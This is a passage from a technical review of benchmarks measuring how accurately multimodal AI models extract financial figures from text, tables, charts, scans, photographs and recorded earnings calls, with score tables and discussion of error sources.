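Few experiments compare all three formats. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,220 multiple-choice items in six versions each, for a total of 61,320 questions. Every version has a context in one format and four options in another. For example, one version might give a recording of a barking dog and four pictures to choose from, while another gives a picture and four recordings.

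| Context → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image → text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text → image | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Image → audio | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Audio → image | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |
| Average | 70.6% | 58.6% | 91.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the models that accept all three formats. Its scores varied by almost 30 points, compared with nine for people.

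The team isolates the effect of a format by swapping it for another and adding up the two resulting changes in accuracy. Replacing text with audio lowers Gemini's accuracy from 88.6 to 60.8 when the context is an image, and from 79.8 to 58.9 when the options are images. These changes add up to −49 points, an average loss of about 24 per swap. The same calculation gives an average loss of 16 or 17 points for replacing images with audio, and 8 for replacing text with images.

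Scores also depend on which format is the context and which is the options. Gemini scored 8.8 points higher with an image as the context and text as the options than the other way round, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored almost 17 points higher. Extraction runs in the easier direction, from a page or a recording to text, so the most relevant rows of the table are the first and third, which still differ by 17.6 points.

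That difference probably makes spoken figures look harder than they are. The recordings include animals, musical instruments and passing vehicles, and only one of the five groups of tasks is about language. Wang and colleagues observe that many models handle speech much better than other sounds. Some wrong options in the language tasks do differ from the correct sentence by a word or a number, the kind of small error that matters in finance.

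The team also gave the models the sound and the image together, with text options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.2 points higher than with images alone, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.4 points lower. Adding a second source with the same content can therefore make a weaker model do worse.

### Disturbing the answer inside the model

These scores don't show where in the model the answers diverge. Van Sprang and colleagues found that more consistent models had more similar representations of a word and a picture of the same thing, but this was only a correlation. Cho and Park changed the internal state directly. They tested three open models on 1,815 XModBench items, each presented as a sound and as an image. A model's answers to the two versions differed on 23 to 70 per cent of the items, depending on the model and the type of task.

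Cho and Park start with the model's internal state just before it answers A, B, C or D. This state is a long list of numbers, most of which have nothing to do with the choice of letter. They trained a simple classifier to predict the model's letter from the list. The classifier computes one score per letter, and its prediction depends only on the differences between the four scores, so it uses only three directions in the space of possible states. Cho and Park call these directions the Answer Subspace.

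They then checked that the directions track the answer. Near the output, the three coordinates were enough to identify the letter the model chose in at least 93.7 per cent of cases. When they shuffled the options among the letters, which often changed the letter the models chose, the coordinates matched the new choice at least 94.8 per cent of the time.

The next step was to push the state along these directions about three quarters of the way through the network:

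h′ = h + αBδ

Here h is the original state, B contains the three directions, δ points from the current answer towards another letter, and α sets the size of the push. The largest push changed at least 83 per cent of the answers. Cho and Park also found two directions outside the Answer Subspace that help predict whether the sound and the image will lead to different answers. Pushing along those two by the same relative amount changed almost nothing.

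Finally, for each model and type of task, they took 60 items on which the sound and the image had led to the same answer. When they pushed the state for one format only, the answers diverged on 77 to 100 per cent of the items, compared with 5 to 25 per cent when they applied the same push to both formats.

The model can therefore give different answers simply because one format leaves its answer state in a different place. Without any intervention, the two states of an item were also 1.9 to 5.3 times farther apart when the answers differed than when they agreed. What moves them apart in normal use is still unknown. The push that produced the effect was 40 times the normal variation in those coordinates. With pushes of five times the normal variation or less, changing the state for one format caused no more disagreement than changing it for both.

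The work does not yet give users a warning signal, because predicting disagreement between formats requires the model's internal states from both, and someone who has only a scan has no second version to run.

### When two sources in one prompt contradict each other

An analyst's prompt often contains several sources, and they may conflict. Tarnbrook's scan gives liabilities of 6,118,200, but a typed memo in the same prompt might give 6,181,200 because someone swapped two digits. Researchers create such conflicts to find out which source a model follows.

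In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions accompanied by an image, a text or both. With only one source, the models gave the answer it supported 82–88 per cent of the time. When the image and text agreed, accuracy rose to 94–96 per cent. When they conflicted, the models followed the image in 30–47 per cent of cases and the text in 42–57 per cent.

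The team then blurred the images for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Image | Right from the image alone | Followed the image over a contradicting text | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Moderate blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

With the strongest blur, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never answered from the image once a contradicting text was present. With a faded scan, an error in an accompanying memo could therefore replace a figure that the model would have read correctly. Pan and colleagues could steer the models towards either source by adjusting a few attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others. This requires access to the network's internals, which customers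 of commercial models don't have.

Models also sometimes follow text over speech when the two conflict. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) paired short recordings with transcripts that had one wrong element. About a quarter of the 57,602 cases involved a changed number, such as "five cats" for "three cats". Although the prompt included a warning that the transcript might be incorrect and an instruction to answer from the recording, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the transcript in 16.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2 per cent, and two open models in 48.8 and 63.2 per cent.

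Gemini answered 97.2 per cent of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so an inability to understand the audio does not explain this. Billa also replaced each recording with an accurate automatic transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts under the same instructions. Gemini then followed the wrong text in only 1.6 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o in 0.9 per cent. The models can follow the instruction, but they do so much less reliably when the source they are told to trust is audio. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), which traces such conflicts through the layers of audio models, reports that the information from the recording can still be recovered from inside the model when it follows the text instead.

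Language made a large difference. Gemini followed the wrong transcript in 8.1 per cent of English cases and 31.8 per cent of Chinese ones. The wording of the prompt mattered as well, as Billa found by testing four versions on Gemini in English and Japanese:

| Instruction about the transcript | Followed the wrong transcript |
|---|---|
| It may contain errors | 19.0% |
| Ignore it completely | 7.9% |
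| Someone has deliberately corrupted it | 3.8% |
| Transcribe the recording first, then answer | 33.0% |

The strongest warning worked best, but it was also true in every case. An ordinary transcript of an earnings call is mostly right, so the same warning may lead a model to reject correct figures. The tests also used older models, which chose between two options after recordings of at most eight seconds, so the percentages are unlikely to hold for an hour-long call.

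Newer models also prefer text, at least when two instructions conflict. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models one instruction as text and an opposing one as an image, for example to reply in French or in German. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the text twice as often as the image and Kimi-K2.6 300 times as often, with the other four models in between. When given only one instruction, all six obeyed images almost as reliably as text. Following an instruction is a different task from reporting a figure, though, so these ratios don't measure extraction errors.

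The preference for text is not universal. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) showed models pictures with conflicting captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked about one or the other. Some models tended to report the picture even when asked about the caption, and others tended to do the reverse. Switching models may therefore change which source the answer reflects.

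The conflicting text can also be the user's own request. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that state the wrong number of objects in a picture. As the true number grew, the models stopped correcting the prompt. If the same happens with financial accounts, asking a model to "confirm that liabilities are 6,181,200" is riskier than asking what the liabilities are.

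In all these tests, one source is clearly wrong for the question asked. But financial sources can differ and both be right. For example, Tarnbrook's net loss of 48.3 million and its adjusted profit of 51 million are both correct. A model that picks only one of them loses information, and none of these experiments measures how often that happens.

### Company figures spread over text, charts and speech

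*OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to a mixed financial prompt, and it divides the figures among three formats. The team started with tables of real data, a quarter of them from the annual accounts of 23 listed companies and the rest about economies, climate and nutrition. For each question, they split the data into three tables, which covered the same ten companies, countries, cities or foods but each had three different items. They turned one table into a written text such as an analyst's report, another into a chart, and the third into a synthetic conversation among four speakers. They also replaced the names with letter codes so that models could not answer from memory.

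In the simpler half of the benchmark, a model first finds the company with a given value for one item. It then uses a second item to pick out another company, and returns a third item for that company. Each step needs a different source. The team produced every question in all six arrangements, so the figures and the answer stay the same and only the format of each table changes. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 models, scored as follows:

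| First step | Second step | Source of the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Text | Chart | 98.4% |
| Speech | Chart | Text | 97.5% |
| Chart | Speech | Text | 75.4% |
| Text | Speech | Chart | 75.0% |
| Text | Chart | Speech | 63.5% |
| Chart | Text | Speech | 60.2% |

The model averaged 78.3 per cent, but it answered only 32.2 per cent of the questions correctly in all six arrangements. It could find a stated value in the conversation and identify the company it belonged to. Extraction usually requires finding the right value for a given company, and the model had much more trouble with that. The models also sometimes marked information as missing when the speakers had given it, which would cause an omission in a financial record.

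The conversations were clean, with a word error rate of about 3 per cent, so a poor phone line would presumably make the results worse. Changing only the order of the three sources in the prompt also changed Gemini's accuracy by up to 12.5 points. Gemini averaged 49.4 per cent on the harder half of the benchmark, which adds sums and averages over several companies and so tests much more than extraction.

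Kim and colleagues used charts and synthetic speech, whereas an analyst may have a scanned table and a real call. No published experiment appears to put a scan, a recording and a table into one prompt and score the extracted figures. Two benchmarks use some similar materials but test forecasting instead of extraction. *MM-FinEval* (2026) combines up to five presentation slides with the audio and transcript of an earnings call. *FinCall-Surprise* (2025) uses material from earnings calls to predict whether results will surprise the market. A model can do well at either task and badly at the other, so forecasting scores don't show how accurately it extracts figures.

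The experiments that control the format mostly use general questions, short inputs and small or open models. Commercial models did better in most of the comparisons that also included small or open ones, so the largest gaps are probably larger than a user of a current commercial model would see. But long inputs could raise the error rate. A REST question has at most 800 characters and Billa's recordings last at most eight seconds, while an annual report can run to hundreds of pages and a call can last an hour.

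## Tests on pages, tables and charts

Benchmarks built from real financial documents are less controlled than the format experiments but closer to an analyst's work. Many give the model the relevant page or excerpt, so it does not have to search a long file.

Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *When Tables Go Crazy*, present Scribe Finance, a set of 1,204 questions about French investment funds. The 232 source documents include full prospectuses and shorter standard disclosures for investors, and a typical question asks what annual charges a fund takes. For questions about text, the model receives characters extracted from the PDF. For questions about tables and charts, it receives an image. The team tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run:

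| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Dialogue, correct earlier answers | Dialogue, model's own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8% | 85.8% | 61.7% | 86.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4% | 80.0% | 45.3% | 73.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.0% | 85.0% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 46.1% | 70.8% | 50.8% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 87.8% | 71.7% | 46.1% | 70.8% | 46.2% |
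| Pixtral-12B | 88.4% | 51.7% | 34.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |

The models score within two points of each other on text but differ widely on tables and charts. The best table scores also look closer to the text scores than they should, because guessing helps more on the table questions. All 501 text questions are open-ended, but 240 of the 488 table questions are yes/no or true/false, so guessing alone would get about 25 per cent of the table questions right. A model that could answer 81 per cent of the table questions and guessed the rest would reach the top score of 85.8 per cent.

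The questions may also be easier than those an analyst would ask. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted them, and tended to produce questions about short, easily found facts, such as an entry fee. A finance expert rewrote or removed three quarters of the drafts, which should have reduced this problem. Three language models then graded the answers by majority vote, and the team acknowledges that these models may have missed subtle numerical errors. The excerpts ran from half a page to 30 pages, whereas a French prospectus can exceed 600 pages.

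### Reading a value off a chart

A table gives its values as numbers, but a chart may show them only as bar heights or line positions. Suppose Tarnbrook publishes a bar chart of third-quarter revenue with an axis from 0 to 1,500 million dollars that is 300 pixels high. Each pixel represents 5 million dollars. The bar for 2026 (1,284.6 million) is 256.9 pixels tall and the bar for 2025 (1,301.2 million) is 260.2, a difference of about three pixels. An error of two pixels changes the 2026 revenue figure by 10 million dollars, or 0.8 per cent. For the restructuring charge of 71.4 million, drawn at the same scale, a two-pixel error is 14 per cent. A model that divides the image into patches of 28 pixels has to locate the top of the bar within a patch that covers 140 million dollars.

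Many charts print their values, which makes reading them more like reading a table. This may explain why FinVision did much better on charts than the Scribe Finance models. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers in FinTech*, tested FinVision, their own system, on 500 documents, 125 of each of four kinds. Two accountants prepared the correct values for 30 fields.

| Document | Precision | Recall | F1 |
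|---|---|---|---|
| Excel financial statements | 0.963 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| PDF research reports | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Charts stored as images | 0.887 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Scanned policy documents | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.834 |

The team also ran an older program that finds names and figures in OCR text. The team reports that FinVision beat this program by 31.4 per cent on charts, which puts the older program's F1 at roughly 0.57 or 0.67, depending on how the team calculated the percentage. A program that uses only text would score close to zero on charts without printed values, so a good share of these charts probably had printed values.

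Newer commercial models also differ most on visual questions. In a leaderboard from Nanonets, a company that sells document extraction software, leading models from 2026 score similarly on text and tables. On questions about images, including charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2 and the others scored in the 60s. Numbers taken from charts therefore need checking against a printed source more often than numbers taken from tables. If a chart has no printed values, the record should mark the number as an estimate, just as it should keep the word "about" when a speaker gives an approximate number.

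### Scans and photographs

FinVision scored lowest on scans. It runs OCR on them first, so OCR mistakes reach the model, whereas spreadsheets need no OCR. But image quality may not explain the whole gap between scans (0.834) and spreadsheets (0.959), because the two groups contain different documents. FinVision's full list of more than 120 fields includes judgements such as how favourable a policy is to an industry. If the accountants' 30 fields included any of these, the policy documents were harder regardless of scan quality.

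Photographs are often harder for models to read than scans. In *FinixDoc*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, discuss the receipts, claims and identity documents that its customers photograph with their phones. Leading models score almost the same on clean, regular pages, which make up most public benchmarks, but most do substantially worse on pages with blur, glare, shadows or creases. Models built for documents do very well on clean pages but often fall behind general-purpose models on these flawed ones. The team suspects that the specialised models are too small and their training data too uniform.

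A high score on a benchmark of clean pages is therefore a poor reason to trust a model with a creased one. According to Wang and colleagues, when an image is too poor to read, models tend to fill the gap with something that fits the context, as with the blurred digit in Tarnbrook's equity. Ant Group's rule for financial documents is that an omission is better than an error, but the team has left it to future work to give models a way to refuse to answer.

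To reduce these misreadings, the team collected more than 4,500 common characters from about 100,000 real financial documents and identified which ones look alike. It then trained its model on page images paired with both the correct text and a version with look-alike characters swapped in, so that the encoder learned to tell them apart. The finished model averaged 81.4 out of 100 on three sets of documents (digital files, photographs and Ant Group's internal paperwork), about five points above the next-best open model. These scores measure how well a model reproduces whole pages, including layout, so they do not show how accurately it extracts individual fields.

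### Misread and misplaced figures in tables

On a clean table image, a model can misread a cell or take the value from the wrong one. *MERIT* (2026), which introduces a training method for such images, sorts 405 errors by the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Cell colour accounted for 83 of them and rarely matters for extraction. Among the remaining 322, the model misread or missed a cell in 57 cases and used the wrong row or column in 27. In 199 cases it had the right cells but calculated or compared the values wrongly, or drew the wrong conclusion. Another language model assigned most of the causes, so the exact split is uncertain, but it suggests that asking only for printed values avoids the largest group of errors.

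Accuracy also varies with a cell's position in the table. *WildTableBench* (2026) reports 2,489 lookups of single cells in images of 50 real spreadsheets. Models generally did best near the top left corner and worse in lower rows and columns further right. On Tarnbrook's income statement, the net loss is in the bottom row and the nine-month figures are on the right, so their position may be one more reason to check them.

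In *TABVERSE* (2026), models given table images often confused header rows with the rows below them. The largest differences appeared when the prompt did not say whether headers count as rows. Asking for "net profit (loss), nine months to 30 September 2026" instead of "the third row" avoids this ambiguity.

A model given a table as text does not have to read pixels, but it still has to choose and interpret cells. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the annual reports of large American companies. They masked one figure in a sentence from the section where management discusses the results, and asked the model to recover it from the tables and the neighbouring sentences. A typical section had 19 tables. Experts checked a smaller set of 300 masked figures, and three language models selected the main set of 2,406.

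| Model | Expert-checked set | Direct lookups in that set | Comparisons in that set | Main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 96.7% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.0% | 66.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.3% | 24.5% | 10.3% | 30.6% |

A direct lookup needs one cell, while a comparison, such as a growth rate, needs the same item from different periods or categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro made seven mistakes and Claude Sonnet 4 made eight on the 212 direct lookups that experts had checked. These models date from mid-2025 and their successors are probably better, but the best result then available was one error in every 25 to 30 lookups, even with perfectly legible tables.

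The expert-checked set is the better guide, despite its small size. The main set contains only figures that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified as recoverable, and in a trial the experts disagreed with 11 of 287 such classifications, or 3.8 per cent. If the main set has the same share of impossible questions, they could account for most of Claude's 4.4 per cent error rate. Requiring all three models to agree also removes difficult cases, which lowers the measured error rate.

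Some errors concerned only the scale or unit. Llama-3.3-70B would have scored 57.7 per cent on the main set instead of 37.0 if Zhang and colleagues had accepted figures that were right apart from their scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 97.8 per cent of the numbers in the main set but only 93.1 per cent of the units. The rule for units is strict, and an answer of "20.2 million" fails if the report has "$20.2 million". The rule for numbers is more lenient and rounds both figures to the precision of the less precise one. A model that gave Tarnbrook's revenue as 1.3 billion dollars would therefore pass whether the report stated 1,284.6 million or the previous year's 1,301.2 million.

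The team warns that even leading models fail on 10 to 20 per cent of calculations that combine three or more items. That range comes from just ten questions in the main set, of which Gemini missed one and Claude two. In one example, a fund had bought 90 per cent of a venture that owned a shopping centre, and the models had to work out the hidden purchase price, 20.2 million dollars. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90 per cent of the centre's full price of 62.1 million and answered 55.9 million. Only Gemini first subtracted the mortgage, which was listed in one of the tables.

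*FAITH* calls all such errors hallucinations, though most are wrong values for items the report does state. The experts also found 824 figures that the tables could not supply. The test left these out, so it does not measure how often a model invents a value when the tables don't provide one.

### Filling in a whole record

Lenders copy a borrower's accounts into a standard form, a job known as financial spreading, and each lender has its own rules about what belongs where. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tested this task on 1,312 fields in 84 documents based on real loan applications. One model extracted the figures and a second assigned them to the lender's fields, with a calculator for any sums.

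The best combination, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted figures and GPT-5.2 assigned them to fields, got 96.5 per cent of fields correct. The result was the same when the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did the extraction, but it fell to 83.0 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 in assigning the figures. Accuracy therefore depended more on assigning figures than on reading them. Most of the remaining errors were correct numbers in the wrong field, especially where debt had to be split into short-term and long-term. Extraction errors were usually values assigned to the wrong period, and seldom misread digits.

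The test comes from Taktile, which sells software for lending decisions, and "correct" means consistent with one lender's rules. Still, the errors it describes fit the other evidence on tables. When the model is strong and the document is legible, a reviewer should check a figure's column heading and definition as carefully as its digits.

Weaker models often failed to complete the form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned an incomplete record in 38.1 per cent of cases and scored 54.6 per cent overall, but 88.2 per cent on the records it did complete, which were probably the easier ones. Stronger models can also fail when a form is long. *ExtractBench* covers 12,867 fields in 35 PDFs. None of the models it tested, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced valid output for a financial reporting form with 369 fields. A program can detect an invalid record immediately, so this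 failure causes delay but is unlikely to put a wrong figure into a valuation. Splitting the form into smaller requests may avoid it.

Lists without a fixed length are more dangerous, because a missing row can go unnoticed. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested models on mortgage applications, using a simple prompt like one someone might type into a chatbot. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference exactly in 77.1 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 76.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51.4 per cent. The models overlooked relevant transactions and included irrelevant ones. Some tasks require applying lending rules as well as reading, so these scores understate how well the models copy a printed amount.

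### Earlier mistakes in a dialogue

Analysts often ask about a document in several steps, and Scribe Finance includes 65 multiple-choice questions set in dialogues of five to ten turns. In one dialogue, the user asks for the maximum entry fee on a 25,000-euro investment in one of a fund's share classes, then asks whether the fee would be different for two other classes, a question whose answer depends on the first.

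Mouilleron and colleagues found that models answered 63 to 86 per cent of the questions in the dialogues correctly when the history contained the correct answer to every earlier question, but only 46 to 59 per cent when it contained the models' own answers. The document and the questions were the same both times, so the drop must come from the earlier answers. For example, if a model overstates the fee for one share class, it will probably also get the comparison with the other classes wrong.

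The team concludes that larger models offer no protection against this drop. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since the range from 46 to 59 per cent is a difference of only eight questions, and the same model scored best under both conditions. The drop itself is more convincing because all six models' scores fell, by 11 to 28 points.

These questions involve arithmetic, so the drop may differ in size for plain extraction, but the mechanism probably still applies. A model that writes a long record in one response also generates each value with the earlier ones in its context. If it has recorded Tarnbrook's total assets in single dollars, it is likely to treat liabilities and equity the same way. Users can make an early mistake less likely to spread by correcting it before asking the next question, or by starting a new conversation for unrelated fields.

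### Answer keys and synthetic documents

All these scores depend on the answer key, and making a key by hand for thousands of real pages takes a lot of work. For *MULTIFINBEN*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026) built the key automatically to test how well models turn images of financial pages into text. The English pages are American company filings, published as web pages. The team made PDFs where none existed, then paired each page image with the most similar passage of the original. For Spanish, Greek and Japanese pages, an OCR program produced the key, and the team removed pages with too many errors.

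GPT-4o, a long-outdated model from 2024, had the highest overall score of the 21 models tested. It scored 78.6 on Spanish pages, 41.9 on Greek, 21.6 on Japanese and 21.4 on English. The English score is probably only half the Greek score because the automatic pairing sometimes supplied the wrong passage or only part of a page, in which case even a perfect transcription would score badly. In the other languages, a model loses marks wherever it is right and the OCR program was wrong.

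The main score also counts the words shared by the output and the answer key, so a misread digit barely changes it, as with the word error rate.

The correct answers for synthetic documents are known in advance, because their makers choose the figures before producing the page. Mantle, which sells software in the market it tests, generates investor letters for its AWE benchmark in five styles, from a short brief to a long report with an appendix. No model can have seen the letters in training. An extracted date must match the correct one to the day, or to the month if the letter gives no day, and a number must be within a small tolerance of the correct value.

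AWE also sorts mistakes by type, which most benchmarks do not. It separates missing values, fabricated values, scale errors, wrong signs, rounding errors and dates up to three days off. But the categories depend on the size of an error, not its cause. "Rounding" covers any number outside the tolerance but within 5 per cent of the correct one. A period error such as Tarnbrook's 2025 revenue could therefore count as rounding, and a user might dismiss it as harmless.

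Synthetic pages can also be too uniform. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, who work for the American insurer John Hancock, generated 3,748 images of cheques and asked models for the payee, amount, date and bank. GPT-5 had the highest F1 of the commercial systems, 0.928, but got all four fields right on only 41.7 per cent of the cheques.

The scoring explains much of this difference. Several models had a recall of almost 1 for dates even though many of their dates were wrong, so a wrong date apparently lowered precision but not recall. If recall is 1, precision can be calculated from F1:

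precision = F1 / (2 − F1)

GPT-5's F1 of 0.772 for dates then means that only 63 per cent of the dates it returned were correct. The same calculation gives 77 per cent for payees, 94 per cent for amounts and almost 100 per cent for banks. Multiplying the four shares gives about 45 per cent of cheques without an error, close to the measured share. The commercial models often returned every string on the cheque that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones.

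Additional training on 2,998 of the synthetic cheques raised the F1 of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to 0.983, higher than any of the commercial systems. Patel and colleagues then tested it on 400 cheques from a public Indian dataset, with different banks and a different date format, and its F1 fell to 0.593. Every cheque in its training data was from 2024, and it returned the date 06/05/2024 for all 400.

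## Tests on recorded earnings calls

An earnings call usually lasts about an hour. Executives read prepared remarks and then answer analysts' questions. Jiang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg say these calls are hard to transcribe because they contain many figures, names and technical terms, and because of accents, telephone audio and people talking over each other.

Telephone audio makes some figures easier to mishear than others. A conventional phone line cuts off sound above roughly 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the difference between s and f, so "sixty" can sound like "fifty". A model could then record Tarnbrook's adjusted profit of 51 million dollars as 61 million, which looks just as plausible.

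### Word error rates on full calls

Bloomberg's benchmark, Earnings25, contains 498 hours of calls from the last quarter of 2025, all by companies in the S&P 500 index. The team scored each system's transcripts in four ways:

| Scoring | Parakeet | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| Number formats and other written forms standardised | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | 6.4% | 8.4% |
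| Both | 6.1% | 8.0% |

Parakeet, from the chip maker Nvidia, was the most accurate system in the test. About two fifths of its raw errors are in capitals and punctuation, which rarely affect a figure. But at an error rate of 6.1 per cent, a 58-minute call at 150 words a minute would still contain about 530 word errors. The team gives no separate error rate for numbers, so it is unclear how many of those errors would change a figure. The team also tested only dedicated speech recognition systems, not models that can answer questions about a recording.

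Parakeet's raw error rate was 15.4 per cent on biotech calls and 15.3 per cent on pharmaceutical calls, though each figure comes from only two or three calls. These industries seem to be exceptions. On a second test set, with one excerpt from each of 290 industries, its raw error rate was 11.1 per cent and its fully standardised error rate was again 6.1 per cent.

Audio models did much worse on full calls in 2025, when Cao and colleagues published FinAudio. Each range in the table covers two datasets:

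| Model | Short clips | Full calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-v3 | 2.1–2.9% | 11.9–15.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3–5.1% | 19.2–28.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 4.0–4.4% | 26.1–42.8% |
| SALMONN-7B | 39.5–51.5% | 83.2–88.5% |

The models received the full calls in 30-second pieces, so length alone can't explain the difference between the results for full calls and short clips. But those pieces could split a sentence, while most of the short clips contained whole sentences. The full calls also came from different datasets from the clips, including Earnings-22, which has a wide range of accents. SALMONN often returned nothing.

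Cao and colleagues describe errors such as "NextEra Energy", an American power company, becoming "Era Energy". The models also got digits wrong and left out currencies. Without its currency, Tarnbrook's 51 million could be dollars or euros.

### Faulty references and newer models

Some of these measured errors came from mistakes in the human reference transcripts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, corrected the transcripts for six Earnings-22 recordings, 115 minutes in total. Its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that the corrections lowered the measured word error rate by 5.6 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell by 6.9 points to 4.4 per cent, so about three fifths of its apparent errors had come from the reference transcripts. Many corrections concerned repeated words or contractions, so the original transcripts did not necessarily contain many wrong figures. FinAudio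 used the original transcripts, so it probably overstates the models' errors too.

On the corrected recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the best dedicated system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which scored 4.1 per cent. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* notes that Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription.

Newer systems do better still on the company's overall index. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed error rates of 1.9 per cent for Scribe v3 and, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.8 per cent at its high setting and 3.6 per cent at its low one. Another multimodal model, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, had a rate of 13.5 per cent. But earnings calls make up only a quarter of the index, and half is people reading out requests to voice assistants. In February, Scribe v2's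 error rate on calls was nearly twice its overall rate, so the newer systems probably also do worse on calls than on the index as a whole.

The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. The leaderboard lists Whisper large-v3 at 4.1 per cent with one provider and 10.1 per cent with another.

A good score on short clips is a weak guide to performance on an hour of audio. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with results up to March 2026. On short clips, Nvidia's Canary Qwen had an error rate of 5.6 per cent and Scribe v2 had one of 5.8 per cent. On long recordings, which include two sets of earnings calls, Canary Qwen's rate was 11.2 per cent and Scribe's was 7.3 per cent. The short and long tests use mostly different material, but within each test both systems transcribed the same recordings.

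### Errors in figures and names

Even a low word error rate can leave many figures wrong. "One point two eight billion" has five words. If each word has a 4.1 per cent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.959⁵, or about 19 per cent. The actual chance is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult passages and numbers were among the easiest values to recover in the test by Baumgartner and colleagues.

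Few tests of financial speech measure accuracy on each type of name or value. *Earnings-21* (2021), a benchmark with 39 hours of calls, breaks errors down this way and reports poor accuracy for some types. Earnings25 and the Artificial Analysis index give only overall error rates.

Tests on other kinds of speech suggest that important words cause a large share of the errors. *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark on understanding meetings, reports that names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the errors that the researchers extracted from one system's transcripts. In English, all the dictation systems tested in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) wrote names correctly less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, but names were only 183 of 10,776 words, so the gap added 0.2 points to that system's word error rate. Much of the difficulty came from whispered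 messages and recordings with a fan running.

### Names and figures from company documents

Before a call, a company usually publishes a press release and often slides, which contain many of the names and figures that its executives will mention. Software can take a list of words from this material and use it for keyword boosting, which raises the probability of listed words when they fit the sound, or for keyword prompting, which gives the list to the speech recognition model as text. In the formula for a blurred digit, both methods change the second factor, how likely each answer is before the model considers the recording.

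In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 630 fifteen-second clips from 46 calls. They gave the systems a list of the people, companies and products named either in the clip or in the whole call. Every system recognised names better with a list. The longer list usually helped less, because some systems inserted names that nobody had spoken in the clip.

Several failures were much more serious than a wrong name. In one clip, a speaker reported increases of 6 and 11 per cent and then mentioned the company Sify. Without a list, the open-source version of Whisper transcribed both percentages correctly but misspelled the name. With "Sify" on the list, it spelled the name correctly but left out both percentages and repeated "Sify" more than a dozen times. In two other clips, OpenAI's paid version of Whisper dropped the introduction of an analyst and switched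 from English to Swedish.

Systems can also invent text even without a list. Deepgram's transcript of one clip contained the speaker label "SMITH", though nobody had said that name. Durmus and colleagues give such cases as examples and do not report how often they occur. They work for Argmax, which developed one of the six systems, but they also report that their own system, when given a list, changed a greeting to "Johan" into one to "Julien".

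These lists were also better than a user could normally prepare, because the team took the names from transcripts of the same calls. A press release would omit some of those names and include others that nobody mentions on the call. An earlier dataset, ConEC, draws its lists largely from slides, press releases and participant details, which is closer to what an analyst has. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* accepts a list of up to 100 words or phrases, enough for the speakers and main products but not for every figure in a long release.

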